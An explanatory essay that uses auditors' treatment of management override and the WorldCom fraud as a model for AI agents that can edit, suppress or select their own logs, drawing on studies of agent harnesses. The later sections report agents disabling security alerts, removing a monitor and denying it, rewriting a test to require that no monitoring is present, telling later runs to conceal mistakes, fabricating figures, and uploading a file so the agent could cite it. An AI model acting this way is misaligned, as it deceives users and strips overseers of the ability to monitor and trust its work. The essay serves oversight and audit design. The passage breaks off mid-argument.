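# Management override of controls as a model for AI agents that control their own logs

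## Management override and how an agent's log is written

Management override of controls occurs when managers use their authority to bypass the checks that bind everyone else in an organisation. Auditors treat it as a fraud risk in every audit, however honest the managers seem, because the people in charge of the accounts can usually also change them. AI agents raise a similar problem. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as running commands or sending email, and people later learn about its work mostly from a log. The software that runs the agent usually writes that log, but in some systems the agent can edit it.

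### Internal control and the people above it

Internal controls are the checks an organisation builds into its work to prevent or detect errors and fraud. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 315* (2022), the Irish audit regulator's edition of an international standard on assessing risk, divides controls into policies, which state what people should or should not do, and procedures, which put the policies into effect. The whole system aims to provide "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty.

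Suppose a clerk at a small company wants to pay £1,200 to a supplier, Harlow Paper. Company policy requires a second signature on every payment, and the banking software will not release the money until a supervisor has signed. A bookkeeper then enters the payment in the accounts as a single record, called a journal entry. If the clerk invents a supplier and bills the company for paper that never arrived, the supervisor may spot the fake invoice, and the bookkeeper may notice that no delivery matches the payment. The clerk needs a careless or dishonest colleague to get away with it.

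Splitting the job up like this is called separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive process so that no single party can both carry it out and hide it. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) internal control rules for federal agencies, calls it "segregation of duties". The duties to keep apart are authority, custody and accounting. For a payment, these are approving it, having access to the money, and keeping the record.

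Unlike the clerk, the finance director has authority over the bookkeeper. In late December, with the company about to miss its profit target, the director tells the bookkeeper to move the Harlow Paper posting into January, and the bookkeeper does it. Both signatures are genuine, the supplier exists and the paper arrived, but the year's costs are now £1,200 too low. That amount is too small to be worth moving, but the same instruction works on a bill a thousand times larger.

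This is management override, which ICAEW's *Addressing the risk of management override in an ISA (UK) audit* (2018) describes as the ability to manipulate accounting records by overriding controls that might otherwise appear to work. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, considers the risk present in every organisation and a totally effective control against it virtually impossible. Separation of duties helps a little, since the director had to go through the bookkeeper. But it cannot rule out override because, as GAO acknowledges, two people can collude. A bookkeeper who simply follows instructions may also take part without knowing that anything is wrong.

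Auditors also have a harder time catching the director than the clerk. Paragraph 11 of the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), the Malaysian edition of the international standard on fraud, explains that managers can often manipulate the accounting records directly or indirectly, present fraudulent financial information, or override the controls that would stop other employees from doing the same. The clerk's fraud leaves a mismatch somewhere in records that other people keep, and an auditor who compares those records has a chance of finding it. The director can override the company's controls and also have the mismatch removed, which leaves the auditor with weaker evidence.

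The revised standard applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 and requires auditors to carry out set procedures against override in every audit. Its examples of override include fictitious journal entries, omitted or delayed transactions, and altered records. Managers can also exploit weak controls over an application's event log, for instance where several people share a generic login and nobody can tell afterwards who did what.

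### From a model's request to a log entry

Now suppose the company gives the clerk's job to an agent. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, borrow a short definition from the programmer Simon Willison: an agent built on a large language model "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model at the centre of the loop only produces text. It cannot open a file or contact a bank. A separate piece of software, the harness, does those things for it, and Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, define the harness by two jobs: it calls tools on the model's behalf, and it writes down what happened during the run. (Researchers who test agents also speak of an "evaluation harness", which in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) means the infrastructure that hosts the agent during a test and handles the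 grading.)

The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent and runs the systems around it, here the paper-buying company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes agent developers responsible for building the logging and deployers responsible for configuring and protecting it. In practice, whoever wrote the harness determines what the log can contain, and the operator determines where the file is stored and which programs may write to it.

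The operator instructs the agent to pay Harlow Paper's invoice if it matches the purchase order. The harness assembles a prompt from the instruction, descriptions of the available tools and the history of the run so far, and sends it to the model. After two turns spent reading the invoice and the order, the model returns structured text that names a payment tool and gives its arguments, the payee (Harlow Paper) and the amount (£1,200). No money has moved yet. The harness extracts the arguments and runs the tool, which sends the payment instruction to the bank and returns "accepted". The harness adds that result to the message history, so that the model has it on the next turn, and writes an entry in the log.

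OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle in the company's coding agent. The model either produces a final answer or requests another tool call, and the cycle repeats until it produces the answer. This can take a handful of turns or thousands, which nobody is going to watch live.

At each stage somebody writes something, somebody else may be in a position to change it, and a trace may exist outside the log:

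| Stage | Who writes | Who could change what the log holds | Where else a trace may exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model requests the payment | The model | The harness, which receives the text and can drop or reword it | The model provider's stored copy of the call; a logging proxy on the connection, if the operator runs one |
| The harness runs the payment tool | The harness | The harness | The operating system's record of processes started and files changed, if the operator keeps one |
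| The tool acts and returns a result | The tool | The tool, which can misreport; the harness, which passes the result on | The outside system, here the bank's statement |
| The harness writes the log entry | The harness | The harness; any tool with write access to the file, and through it the agent; the operator | A copy on another machine, if anyone made one |

The last row is the most relevant to the comparison with the finance director. Pirch and colleagues studied a family of open-source assistants that run on a user's own machine and accept third-party add-ons called skills. Most of these agents keep a simple text log in JSON format, which a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. An agent that can run shell commands can edit the log like any other text file. Ordinary operating systems have for decades offered protections such as append-only files, where a program can add lines but not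 change existing ones. Pirch and colleagues found that agent logs mostly lack that level of protection.

Even where the agent cannot alter the log file, the log still comes from a single source. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks, and in all sixteen the harness was the only writer of the record. The traces in the right-hand column may well exist, but an outsider has to know about them, obtain them and match them up. Each trace is also partial. The provider's copy shows what the model requested but doesn't prove that the tool ran, and the bank's statement proves that money moved but doesn't show whether the agent had checked the purchase order.

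Some agents go further and write their own log entries. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) describes a small prototype agent that reviews a person's phone reminders and decides which to add, change or remove. On each run, the agent saves a log of the data it examined, its decision on each reminder and its reasoning. Users or researchers choose what goes into the log by editing a file of instructions to the agent. This design is sensible for a research prototype, but the reasons in the log are the agent's own account, and reasons are the hardest part of a log to check against an outside trace.

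### Occurrence, completeness and integrity

The agent's run for Harlow Paper leaves a log of three entries:

| Entry | Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 | Read invoice 417 from Harlow Paper | Amount due: £1,200 |
| 2 | 10:03 | Looked up purchase order 88 | Amount agreed: £1,200 |
| 3 | 10:04 | Paid Harlow Paper | £1,200, accepted |

Auditors already have terms for most of what can be wrong with the log. Occurrence means that everything recorded really happened. The log fails on occurrence if the agent never opened the purchase order and invented entry 2. Completeness means that everything that happened was recorded. If the agent also emailed the invoice to an outside address at 10:05 and didn't log it, the log is incomplete even though all three of its entries are true. Both terms come from IAASA's edition of the standard, which lists the assertions auditors use to consider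 how accounts can mislead. GAO uses the same two concepts, but calls occurrence "validity", and states that these objectives apply to any activity in an organisation, not only finance. An operator can apply them to a log of tool calls.

A log has integrity if its entries have not changed since they were written. Suppose entry 3 originally read £1,900, the true amount, and somebody edited it to £1,200 at 11:00. The log then lacks integrity. Auditing standards use "integrity of information" more broadly, to include completeness, accuracy and validity. The narrow sense is closer to GAO's definition for information security, which is about guarding against improper modification or destruction. It is the useful sense for logs because it separates the question of whether an entry was true when the harness wrote it from the question of whether the entry has changed since.

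A log can have integrity and still fail every other test. Suppose the harness recorded a £1,900 payment as £1,200 and nobody has changed the file since. The log's integrity is intact, but it fails on occurrence, because no £1,200 payment took place, and on completeness, because the £1,900 payment is missing. An auditor might instead classify this error under accuracy, which the standards list separately. The unrecorded email also leaves the log incomplete without affecting its integrity. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) notes that a signed, tamper-evident log "cannot show events it never recorded".

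The three properties also need different checks. To test occurrence, a reader starts from an entry and looks for the event, for example by asking the bank about the payment in entry 3. To test integrity, the reader needs evidence of what the entries were at an earlier time, such as an old copy. Completeness is harder to test because the reader cannot start from a missing entry. The reader has to start from a source outside the log, such as the bank statement or the mail server, and check whether each event there has an entry, so someone who has only the log cannot test completeness.

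An honest agent's log can also have gaps of this kind. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding tasks, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues point out that the resulting record contains nothing false and no sign that anything is missing. In an audit this would count as error, not fraud, because the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of ISA 240 distinguishes the two by intention. But a reader cannot tell from the log whether a gap was accidental or deliberate.

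According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has identified the integrity of audit trails as a gap and called for logging that resists tampering by the agent systems themselves. Meanwhile, operators, auditors and investigators have to work with the logs that exist. A month after the payment, someone at the company opens the Harlow Paper log to find out whether the agent checked the purchase order before it paid. The second of the log's three lines records that it did, but the agent can write to the log, so the reader has to decide how far to trust that entry.

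## What auditors must do about override in every audit

Auditors who examine accounts that managers could have changed face much the same decision as the reader of the Harlow Paper log. Part of that decision is already made, because the international standard on fraud, ISA 240 (Revised), specifies some of the tests in advance.

### A risk that auditors cannot assess away

Auditors normally decide how much to test by estimating how likely each part of the accounts is to be wrong and whether the company's controls would catch the error. They test less where errors are unlikely and the controls would probably catch them. For example, if a supervisor has properly signed every payment in a sample, the auditor may reasonably look at fewer invoices.

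This approach does not work for override, because working controls are no evidence that managers have not overridden them. An auditor who tested the controls on the Harlow Paper payment would find nothing wrong with them, even though the year's costs were too low. Asking managers whether they have overridden controls is not much better.

Paragraph 40 in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the standard requires auditors to treat override as a risk of material misstatement due to fraud in every audit, "irrespective of the auditor's assessment" of that risk. (A misstatement is material if it is large or serious enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts.) The stated reason is that managers can override controls in unpredictable ways. Under paragraph 47, an auditor who considers the risk tiny must still carry out the procedures in paragraphs 48 to 52.

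Auditors presume that revenue carries a fraud risk, but they can rebut that presumption, for example where a company's revenue is rent from a single property with a single tenant. The standard does not let them rebut the risk of override.

The auditor can use judgement to add to the compulsory tests, but not to drop any of them. For example, if the managers' bonuses depend on profit, the auditor may conclude that the managers have a particular reason to leave out expenses. Paragraph A118 then calls for further tests aimed at missing expenses.

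Paragraph 42, which applies to tests for any kind of fraud, forbids auditors to design procedures that favour evidence supporting management's account or exclude evidence against it. An auditor who checks the Harlow Paper bill by asking the finance director for the paperwork has let the director choose the evidence. Writing to Harlow Paper is better, provided the auditor keeps control of the letter and the reply.

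Paragraph 43 requires auditors to be somewhat unpredictable, because people who know what auditors usually check can hide things more easily. If the auditor only looks at bills above £5,000, a dishonest director can keep every false posting below that amount. The auditor might test some small bills, visit a warehouse unannounced, or change the sampling method from year to year.

### Testing journal entries

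The best-known compulsory procedure is testing journal entries. Paragraph 48 covers entries in the general ledger, the company's main accounting record, and adjustments that managers make directly to the figures in the financial statements. Either can change the reported profit without any money moving, so customers, suppliers and banks may not notice.

Software that posts entries automatically makes fewer accidental errors, but a manager may still be able to change the amounts it posts. According to paragraph A138, this kind of intervention may leave little or no visible evidence.

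Suppose the bookkeeper posted the Harlow Paper bill on 20 December. To move it into January, the bookkeeper makes an entry on 31 December that removes £1,200 from the year's paper costs, then posts the bill again on 2 January. The auditor needs to find the 31 December entry.

The auditor begins by asking the people who prepare the accounts whether they know of any inappropriate or unusual entries. A bookkeeper may answer a direct question about something they would never have reported unprompted. According to an article in the Journal of Accountancy on an earlier US fraud standard, people who knew of a fraud have often said afterwards that they would have told someone, "but nobody asked".

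Next, under paragraph 49(b), the auditor obtains evidence that the list of entries is complete. The list usually comes from the company, so the director may have had a chance to edit it. Say the director hands over every entry except the one of 31 December. The entries for paper costs on the list add up to £48,000, but the accounts report paper costs of £46,800. A cost account starts each year at zero, so the entries should add up to the reported figure, and the £1,200 gap means that something is missing. For an account that carries a balance forward, such as cash, the sum is:

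opening balance + all entries in the period = closing balance

The standard also suggests that the auditor can respond to the risk of data manipulation by extracting the data directly from the company's system instead of accepting a list. Paragraph A141 adds a check on whether the entries have stayed intact through every stage of processing.

Auditors must check that the list of entries is complete before selecting any to test, because they can only select from what is on the list. Suppose the year has 20,000 entries, and a search for manual, round-number, year-end postings would find 40, including a false one. If the director has removed the false entry, the search finds 39, the paperwork for all 39 is in order, and the auditor concludes that the books are clean. Even testing all 19,999 remaining entries could lead to the same wrong conclusion. Anyone who samples an agent's log faces the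 same limit.

The check establishes only that the list matches the accounts. If nobody had ever posted the Harlow Paper bill, the list would still match, and auditors would need an outside source, such as the delivery records, to find the missing cost.

With a complete list, the auditor selects entries to examine. Paragraph 49(c) makes entries at the end of the period compulsory, because managers often make fraudulent ones then, when they know how far they are from their target. The auditor decides whether to test the rest of the year as well. Appendix 4 of the standard offers further considerations for choosing entries, and the PCAOB's *AS 2401* describes what suspicious ones tend to look like. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, regulates the auditors of US public companies, and AS 2401 is its standard on fraud.) Typical signs are:

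- a seldom-used or unrelated account
- an author who does not normally make entries
- a posting at or after the end of the period with little or no explanation
- a round number, or amounts that keep ending in the same digits

The entry of 31 December has at least two of these signs, so it should be among those selected.

Finally, the auditor traces each selected entry to its supporting documents and asks what the business reason for it was. A supplier's credit note would justify taking £1,200 out of the year's costs, but here the auditor finds a delivery note dated 18 December and an email from the finance director, neither of which explains why the cost belongs in January. This step depends on reliable documents, and the PCAOB acknowledges that auditors are not trained to authenticate them and that several people working together can make false evidence look persuasive.

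### Estimates and unusual transactions

Managers can also override controls by biasing estimates, which doesn't require an odd-looking entry. Every company has to estimate amounts such as how much its customers will never pay, and a manager who wants to report a higher profit can choose a low figure. ISA 240 (Revised) requires auditors to compare earlier estimates with what happened. Suppose the finance director predicted £20,000 of unpaid bills last year and the true figure was £45,000. That might be bad luck, but bias becomes a more plausible explanation if the director's other estimates also erred in the direction that raised profit. When auditors find signs of possible bias, paragraph 51 requires them to reconsider the estimates as a whole, because each one may look defensible alone.

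Paragraph 52 covers large transactions outside the company's normal business. The auditor must evaluate whether the business reason for a deal, or the lack of one, suggests that managers made it to falsify the accounts or hide a theft. Paragraph A153 gives warning signs, including a needlessly complex structure, a buyer without the money to pay, and managers who care more about the deal's accounting treatment than its economics.

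These procedures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Auditors must also consider whether a particular company needs further tests. Even a properly conducted audit may miss a material misstatement (paragraph 10).

### How WorldCom hid its line costs

WorldCom, a US telecommunications company, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, less than a month after it announced that it had wrongly moved $3.852 billion of costs out of its expenses. Its board asked three newly appointed directors to investigate. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) found more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries made between 1999 and 2002.

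The largest group concerned line costs, the costs of carrying calls and data across networks. They made up about half of WorldCom's expenses, and investors watched them closely as a percentage of revenue. On 17 April 2001, operating managers concluded that they could not get the first-quarter figure down from about 50% to the 41% of a year earlier. Nine days later, WorldCom reported 42%.

WorldCom got there largely by recording $544 million of line costs as assets. An ordinary expense reduces profit immediately, whereas the cost of an asset such as a cable reduces profit gradually over the years the company uses it. Recording an expense as an asset raises this year's profit, even though the company has spent the same money. WorldCom's own policy prohibited this for line costs, but the company repeated it for five quarters, to a total of about $3.5 billion. In the second quarter of 2001, an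 entry of $560 million turned a pre-tax loss of $401 million into a reported profit of $159 million.

Beresford and colleagues concluded that Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, appears to have decided on the scheme with the involvement, or at least the cooperation, of the controller, David Myers, and the director of general accounting, Buford Yates. They could not interview any of the three, so they left open how the men arrived at it and what the chief executive knew. More junior accountants made the entries on orders from the top of the finance department. For the first quarter of 2001, a manager booked $771 million of adjustments from a single page of amounts and account numbers. This did not seem odd to her because she often booked entries of $500 million to $1 billion without detailed support.

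WorldCom controlled capital spending by ordinarily requiring an Authorization for Expenditure, a form used to approve and track the money, for projects such as a new cable. Accountants at headquarters made the line-cost entries without this form, directly in the general ledger as corporate adjustments, and the property accountants then created matching assets by hand. The control could therefore have worked perfectly for every real project and still missed these entries.

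The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, checked the approval process and small samples of capital projects. According to one employee, Myers said that Andersen never audited the improper entries because it reviewed the authorisation forms. Its samples came from an incomplete population. Andersen asked management for a list of significant "top-side" entries, those made by headquarters after a quarter ended, but its working papers contain no such lists. The partner in charge later told Congress that WorldCom had never supplied the entries. Andersen also asked repeatedly for access to the computerised general ledger. WorldCom's managers refused, and Andersen apparently accepted this without complaining to the board's audit committee.

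Andersen had considered the kind of fraud that occurred. At a meeting in June 2001, its staff discussed how managers might falsify the accounts and identified improper capitalisation of costs and top-side entries as significant risks. They judged these relatively unlikely and concluded that their existing procedures were adequate. Year after year, Andersen rated the risk of fraud as moderate at most. Paragraph 40 now rules out this reasoning, although a rule requiring auditors to test journal entries would not by itself have given Andersen access to the ledger.

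WorldCom's managers also benefited from knowing Andersen's plans. In August 2001, an employee circulated Andersen's proposed tests of capital spending, which included a review of the account for projects still under construction, where the first-quarter line costs were recorded. Six days later, the head of property accounting began moving those costs out, recording $544 million as ten assets of exactly $54.4 million each. Beresford and colleagues thought the timing of this transfer and a similar one in September clearly suggested an attempt to keep the costs away from the auditors.

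Andersen's software did not detect the false entries either. It looked for unusual changes in the figures from one period to the next, and the entries were meant to keep the ratio of line costs to revenue steady.

The scheme eventually came to light through the general ledger. In May 2002, an operations director who had just received full access to the accounting system found the entries within about ten minutes. Meanwhile, WorldCom's internal auditors, who reported mainly to Sullivan, were moving up a review of capital spending, and they kept going when he asked them to delay it. One of them, Gene Morse, got access to the journal-entry system and quickly found large, round-dollar postings labelled "prepaid capacity".

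On 17 June, two of Morse's colleagues asked the accountant who had posted one of the entries what it was for. She did not know and suggested asking Yates or Myers. Yates referred them to Myers, who admitted that he had no support for the entries and was not going to create any. The internal auditors had in effect carried out the journal-entry test, this time with full access to the ledger. They also had the advantage that Sullivan's team could disguise the entries or move them between accounts, but could not delete them without reducing the reported profit.

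The case gives mixed support for asking staff. Many people in the finance department knew about the entries, and some refused to make them. But when the internal auditors questioned two accountants in May 2002, the accountants revealed much less than they knew. In an earlier episode, British employees did tell Andersen's UK team that US managers had ordered a $33.6 million reduction in recorded line costs without supporting documents. Andersen's US team seems to have accepted senior management's explanation. Asking staff can point an auditor to a false entry, but the auditor still has to examine it.

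### The US standards

Andersen's audits of WorldCom fell under an older US standard, preserved as the PCAOB's *AU Section 316A*, which applied to periods ending on or after 15 December 1997. It guided auditors on how to respond to the results of their fraud-risk assessment, so their response depended heavily on that assessment being right. AS 2401 descends directly from the standard's replacement, which the PCAOB dates to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2002.

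AS 2401 closely resembles the international standard on override. The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* summarises the required procedures as examining journal entries, reviewing estimates for bias, and evaluating the business purpose of significant unusual transactions. Under AS 2401, the auditor should select and test specific journal entries even where the company's controls over them work. Auditors should not assume that managers are honest or dishonest, and should keep the possibility of fraud in mind whatever they believe about management's honesty. The PCAOB has an open project to revise the standard, partly to deal with changes in technology.

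Audits of US private companies, non-profits and governments follow standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In August 2026 it approved a new fraud standard, SAS 151. Auditors will have to understand any whistleblower programme the company has, and meet more detailed requirements when they find or suspect fraud (AICPA, *New Auditing Standard Clarifies and Enhances CPAs’ Responsibilities Relating to Fraud*, 2026). The definition of fraud and the aim of reasonable assurance stay the same. Firms can adopt the standard early (Journal of Accountancy, *ASB approves standard on auditors’ responsibilities relating to fraud*).

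| Standard | Audits it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| ISA 240 (Revised) | Audits under the international standards | Periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 |
| AS 2401 | US public companies | Already in force; its predecessor dates from periods beginning on or after 15 December 2002 |
| SAS 151 | US private companies, non-profits and governments | Periods ending on or after 15 December 2028 |

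For a company whose financial year is the calendar year, the revised international standard first applies to 2027 and SAS 151 to 2028. The gap between their effective dates looks longer because one date refers to the beginning of a period and the other to the end.

### Auditors often do the test badly

Making a test compulsory doesn't ensure that auditors do it well. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* reports that the regulator's staff continue to find "a large number of deficiencies" in how auditors examine journal entries for fraud. Its examples come from inspections of firms that audit smaller public companies. Some auditors selected no entries to test for fraud. Others set criteria for suspicious entries and found entries that met them, but tested none, or tested only some without an adequate reason for leaving out the rest.

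Auditors also commonly failed to test whether the population of entries was complete. This is particularly worrying because the file can look thorough, with sensible criteria and a well-documented sample, even though the sample came from a list that management supplied and nobody checked.

The PCAOB staff do not report how many audits fell short or whether any missed a fraud, and their examples may not reflect the work of the largest firms. Still, these auditors had a detailed standard to follow and knew that a regulator might inspect their files. The staff also describe better practices at some firms, which use software to check completeness and select entries, and require the audit team to consult colleagues if it doesn't test every entry selected.

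## How an agent can edit, suppress or select its log entries

An agent may be able to edit, suppress or select its log entries, which makes its log as unreliable as a list of journal entries from a dishonest finance director. Editing means changing or deleting an entry after the harness has written it. Suppressing means preventing the system from producing an entry or delivering an alert. Selecting means deciding what to record and how to describe it, including in summaries and in the agent's account of its own success.

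Each ability depends on a different permission, so an operator who takes one away may leave the other two in place.

| Ability | What the agent needs | What fails | What a later reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Permission to change the stored log | Integrity, and usually occurrence or completeness as well | An ordinary log, unless the reader has an older copy |
| Suppressing | Control over the settings or code that produce entries and alerts | Completeness, or only the delivery of an alert | An orderly log that nobody has altered |
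| Selecting | The job of writing a summary, a report or a log entry | Completeness, and occurrence if the account is false | A plausible account of the run |

### Editing

Suppose purchase order 88 was for £1,100, not £1,200. The agent wrongly paid Harlow Paper's invoice, and the harness correctly logged the agreed amount as £1,100. If the agent later changes that figure to £1,200, the log fails on both integrity and occurrence. If the agent deletes the entry instead, the log is incomplete.

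An agent can edit its log entries if it has permission to change the stored file. Often nobody has to grant that permission deliberately. The harness must be able to write to the log, and if the agent's tools run under the same user account, they can write to it too.

Pirch and colleagues found a related weakness in all four open-source assistants they tested (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw). The code that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. Operating systems normally separate the two so that a misbehaving program cannot change the rules about which files it may open.

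An append-only log would prevent edits, although an agent that writes its own entries could still add a false one. It also doesn't suit some harnesses, such as SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent, which rewrite their whole record at every step. An append-only file would block those saves.

A month later, the reader sees an invoice, an order and a payment, each for £1,200. A company's accounts would offer more clues, because a reversed posting stays in the ledger and a deleted one leaves totals that don't match. An agent's log usually has no total to check against, and an edited line overwrites the original.

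Careful edits are also hard to spot by reading. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 agent records and assigned three human annotators to each altered copy. By majority vote, the annotators judged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals to be altered. The researchers had screened out obvious changes, so people might catch an agent's clumsier edits more often.

### Suppressing

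An agent can suppress an entry without access to the log file if it controls something earlier or later in the process, such as the setting that determines what the harness logs, the code that writes the entries, or the list of people who receive alerts. Pirch and colleagues note that OpenClaw-style assistants can modify their own code. Coding agents may have this control simply because their job is to change code and settings.

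The email of the Harlow Paper invoice could have gone unrecorded because the agent turned off email logging before sending it. The log file would look the same if the harness had logged the email and the agent had then deleted the entry. An older copy of the log would reveal the deletion but not the suppression, because a suppressed entry is never written.

An agent can also suppress alerts, which stops people from hearing about a problem even while the system keeps a full record of it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened its internal monitoring during routine engineering work. One agent had been told not to post messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. It decided that this instruction covered alerts to the security team and turned them off. Another removed a monitor from a program it was migrating and denied it when the user asked.

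These incidents concerned alerts and a monitor, and no agent edited a log. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the monitor in the Slack case kept recording its findings, so someone could have read them later, but no human received an alert at the time. In the migration case, no monitor remained to produce findings. The agents had also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence, so the test would have falsely reassured anyone who relied on it.

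Help Net Security also reports several cases in which an OpenAI agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off, while the agent itself was still monitored. A complete log of the agent's own tool calls would include the launch but might contain nothing about what the new deployment did afterward.

OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for the October incidents. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company sees "benign" over-persistence as one possibility, which would mean the agents were too determined to finish their tasks and were not trying to escape oversight. OpenAI is also testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring. The answer matters for predicting what agents will do next, but the alerts and findings are missing whatever the cause.

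### Selecting

Selection is the hardest of the three to prevent, because it requires no special permission. Even if an operator locks the log file and all its settings, the agent still chooses what to write in its final message to the user. If people rely on that message instead of the log, they are in effect using a record the agent wrote.

Suppose the agent searches for the Harlow Paper order and finds nothing. It searches again, finds an order from a different supplier for the same amount, and reports "purchase order checked, amounts match". Both parts of that report are defensible, but it is incomplete because it leaves out the failed search and the wrong supplier. If the agent had never searched, the report would also fail on occurrence, because it would record a check that didn't happen. The report's integrity is intact in both cases, since nobody has changed it.

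Whether an omission counts as a failure also depends on what the log is supposed to cover. If the operator requires the agent to record every tool call, leaving out the failed search breaks the rule. But if the agent has to record only the important steps and decides which those are, it can omit the search and still comply. A reader can test whether the log is complete only if someone other than the agent has set its scope.

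Users may see only part of the record even when a full one exists. Pirch and colleagues explain that in OpenClaw-style assistants, how much of the message history reaches the user depends partly on the messaging channel and the configured level of detail. An agent that can change those settings can therefore affect what the user sees without editing the history.

Agents can also select what to record when they summarise their work. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long run an agent may summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. If the summary leaves out a mistake, the agent may lose access to that information. The mistake will also be missing from the log if the harness keeps only the summaries.

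One of the six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour that came with OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, concerned summaries that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote during its training. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), many instances of the model added instructions to conceal mistakes or misaligned behaviour from the user. One agent that could not find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. Another noticed that the versions of some sources did not match their labels, and told its continuation not to mention this.

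OpenAI detected such concealment in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27% of those from the training of GPT-6 Astra, according to Mediafax's Romanian news report *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. The newer model may conceal less, but some of the fall could reflect less explicit wording, because a monitor that reads summaries most easily catches concealment that the model states openly. The figures also come from training, so they don't show how often agents do this for real users.

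OpenAI could find these cases because it had the summaries. A user who received only the final answer would have seen a set of historical figures with no sign that the agent had made them up. Another of the six reports describes such a case, in which a model could not retrieve earnings figures for a California county, so it fabricated them and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for.

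An agent can also try to create the evidence for its own account. In another case from the same set, a user asked an unreleased model for a list of large lakes. The model used a program to find the correct answer, but its instructions called for a citation from the web browser, so it uploaded its own file to the internet in order to cite it. According to Mediafax, the upload succeeded but the attempt to cite the file failed. If the citation had worked, a reader who followed it would have found a document that seemed to support the answer but that the agent itself had uploaded.

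### How common the exposure is

Most of the evidence on how agent software keeps records comes from open-source coding tools. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen frameworks that supply a harness, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Three of the sixteen harnesses, Cline, moatless-tools and deepseek-harness, keep a log that the harness only adds to. The other thirteen have no such log. Deepseek-harness also computes a checksum over its log, a short value that changes if the contents do. But an outsider has to trust the harness for both the checksum and the log.

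Dai and colleagues also graded how each framework treats its main record of a session. Fourteen of the sixteen either keep no lasting record or have a harness that rewrites or deletes the record in normal operation. Cline and moatless-tools are among the fourteen even though they keep append-only logs, because those logs are separate from the session record. Routine rewriting makes tampering harder to detect, since changes to the file are normal.

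A language model scored each framework in three passes and had to cite a file and line number for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that met the standard. Human annotators rechecked some of the first model's verdicts on other questions, but none of these sixteen. The sample leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, and an operator can add its own logging around any framework. So the audit is good evidence of what operators get by default, but weaker evidence of how well any particular company protects its logs.

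The audit measures whether agents have the opportunity to tamper with their logs, and an agent on one of these frameworks may never do so. But records can be wrong without any tampering. The clearest case is SWE-agent, the coding harness that rejects a reply containing several tool calls. Dai and colleagues used the unmodified harness for 28 coding runs with GPT-5.5, and in 19 of them the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. They found the gaps only because they had kept a separate log outside the harness.

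37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing. The model had sent 21 of them in the same reply as other calls, and 14 included a timeout setting that SWE-agent does not accept. The researchers could not explain the other two.

SWE-agent had refused these calls, so the gaps mostly concern actions the model attempted but did not carry out. They are less serious than a payment missing from the log, but an investigator may still care about attempts. If the Harlow Paper agent tried to email the invoice to a stranger and the harness rejected the request over a formatting error, the company would probably want to know.

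Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records from five harnesses with their outside log, and judged that 33 would mislead a reader. They counted a record as misleading if the harness had dropped something the model produced partway through the run, or had stored its own text as if the model had written it. SWE-agent produced 31 of the 33, out of 84 records. The other four harnesses produced only two, out of 281 records, both from aider. The true total is probably a little higher, because the automated check caught only 15 of the 19 incomplete GPT-5.5 records.

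The number of misleading records also varied by model. Of SWE-agent's 28 records with each model, 4 were misleading with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 and 15 with GPT-5.5. The models differ in how often they send calls that SWE-agent rejects, so an operator who tests a log with one model and then switches to another may start losing entries without changing the harness. No run lasted more than seven minutes, and the study does not show whether longer runs lose more entries.

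None of these gaps was intentional, and known cases of agents deliberately tampering with logs are rarer. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent both exceeded the scope of its task and was deceptive in some way, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

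METR compiled that list before OpenAI's October incidents, and in one of those an agent did remove a monitor. The list relies mainly on public reports, and METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or chose not to disclose. An agent that successfully erased the evidence would probably not appear on the list.

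## Where the comparison between managers and agents holds and where it fails

Like operators of AI agents, auditors cannot count on detecting a successful cover-up, and they presume a risk of management override in every audit. Whether operators should presume the same risk for agents depends on how much of the auditors' reasoning applies to agents.

### The argument for presuming the risk

The auditors' argument has three premises:

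1. Managers can alter the evidence that an auditor would use to check them.
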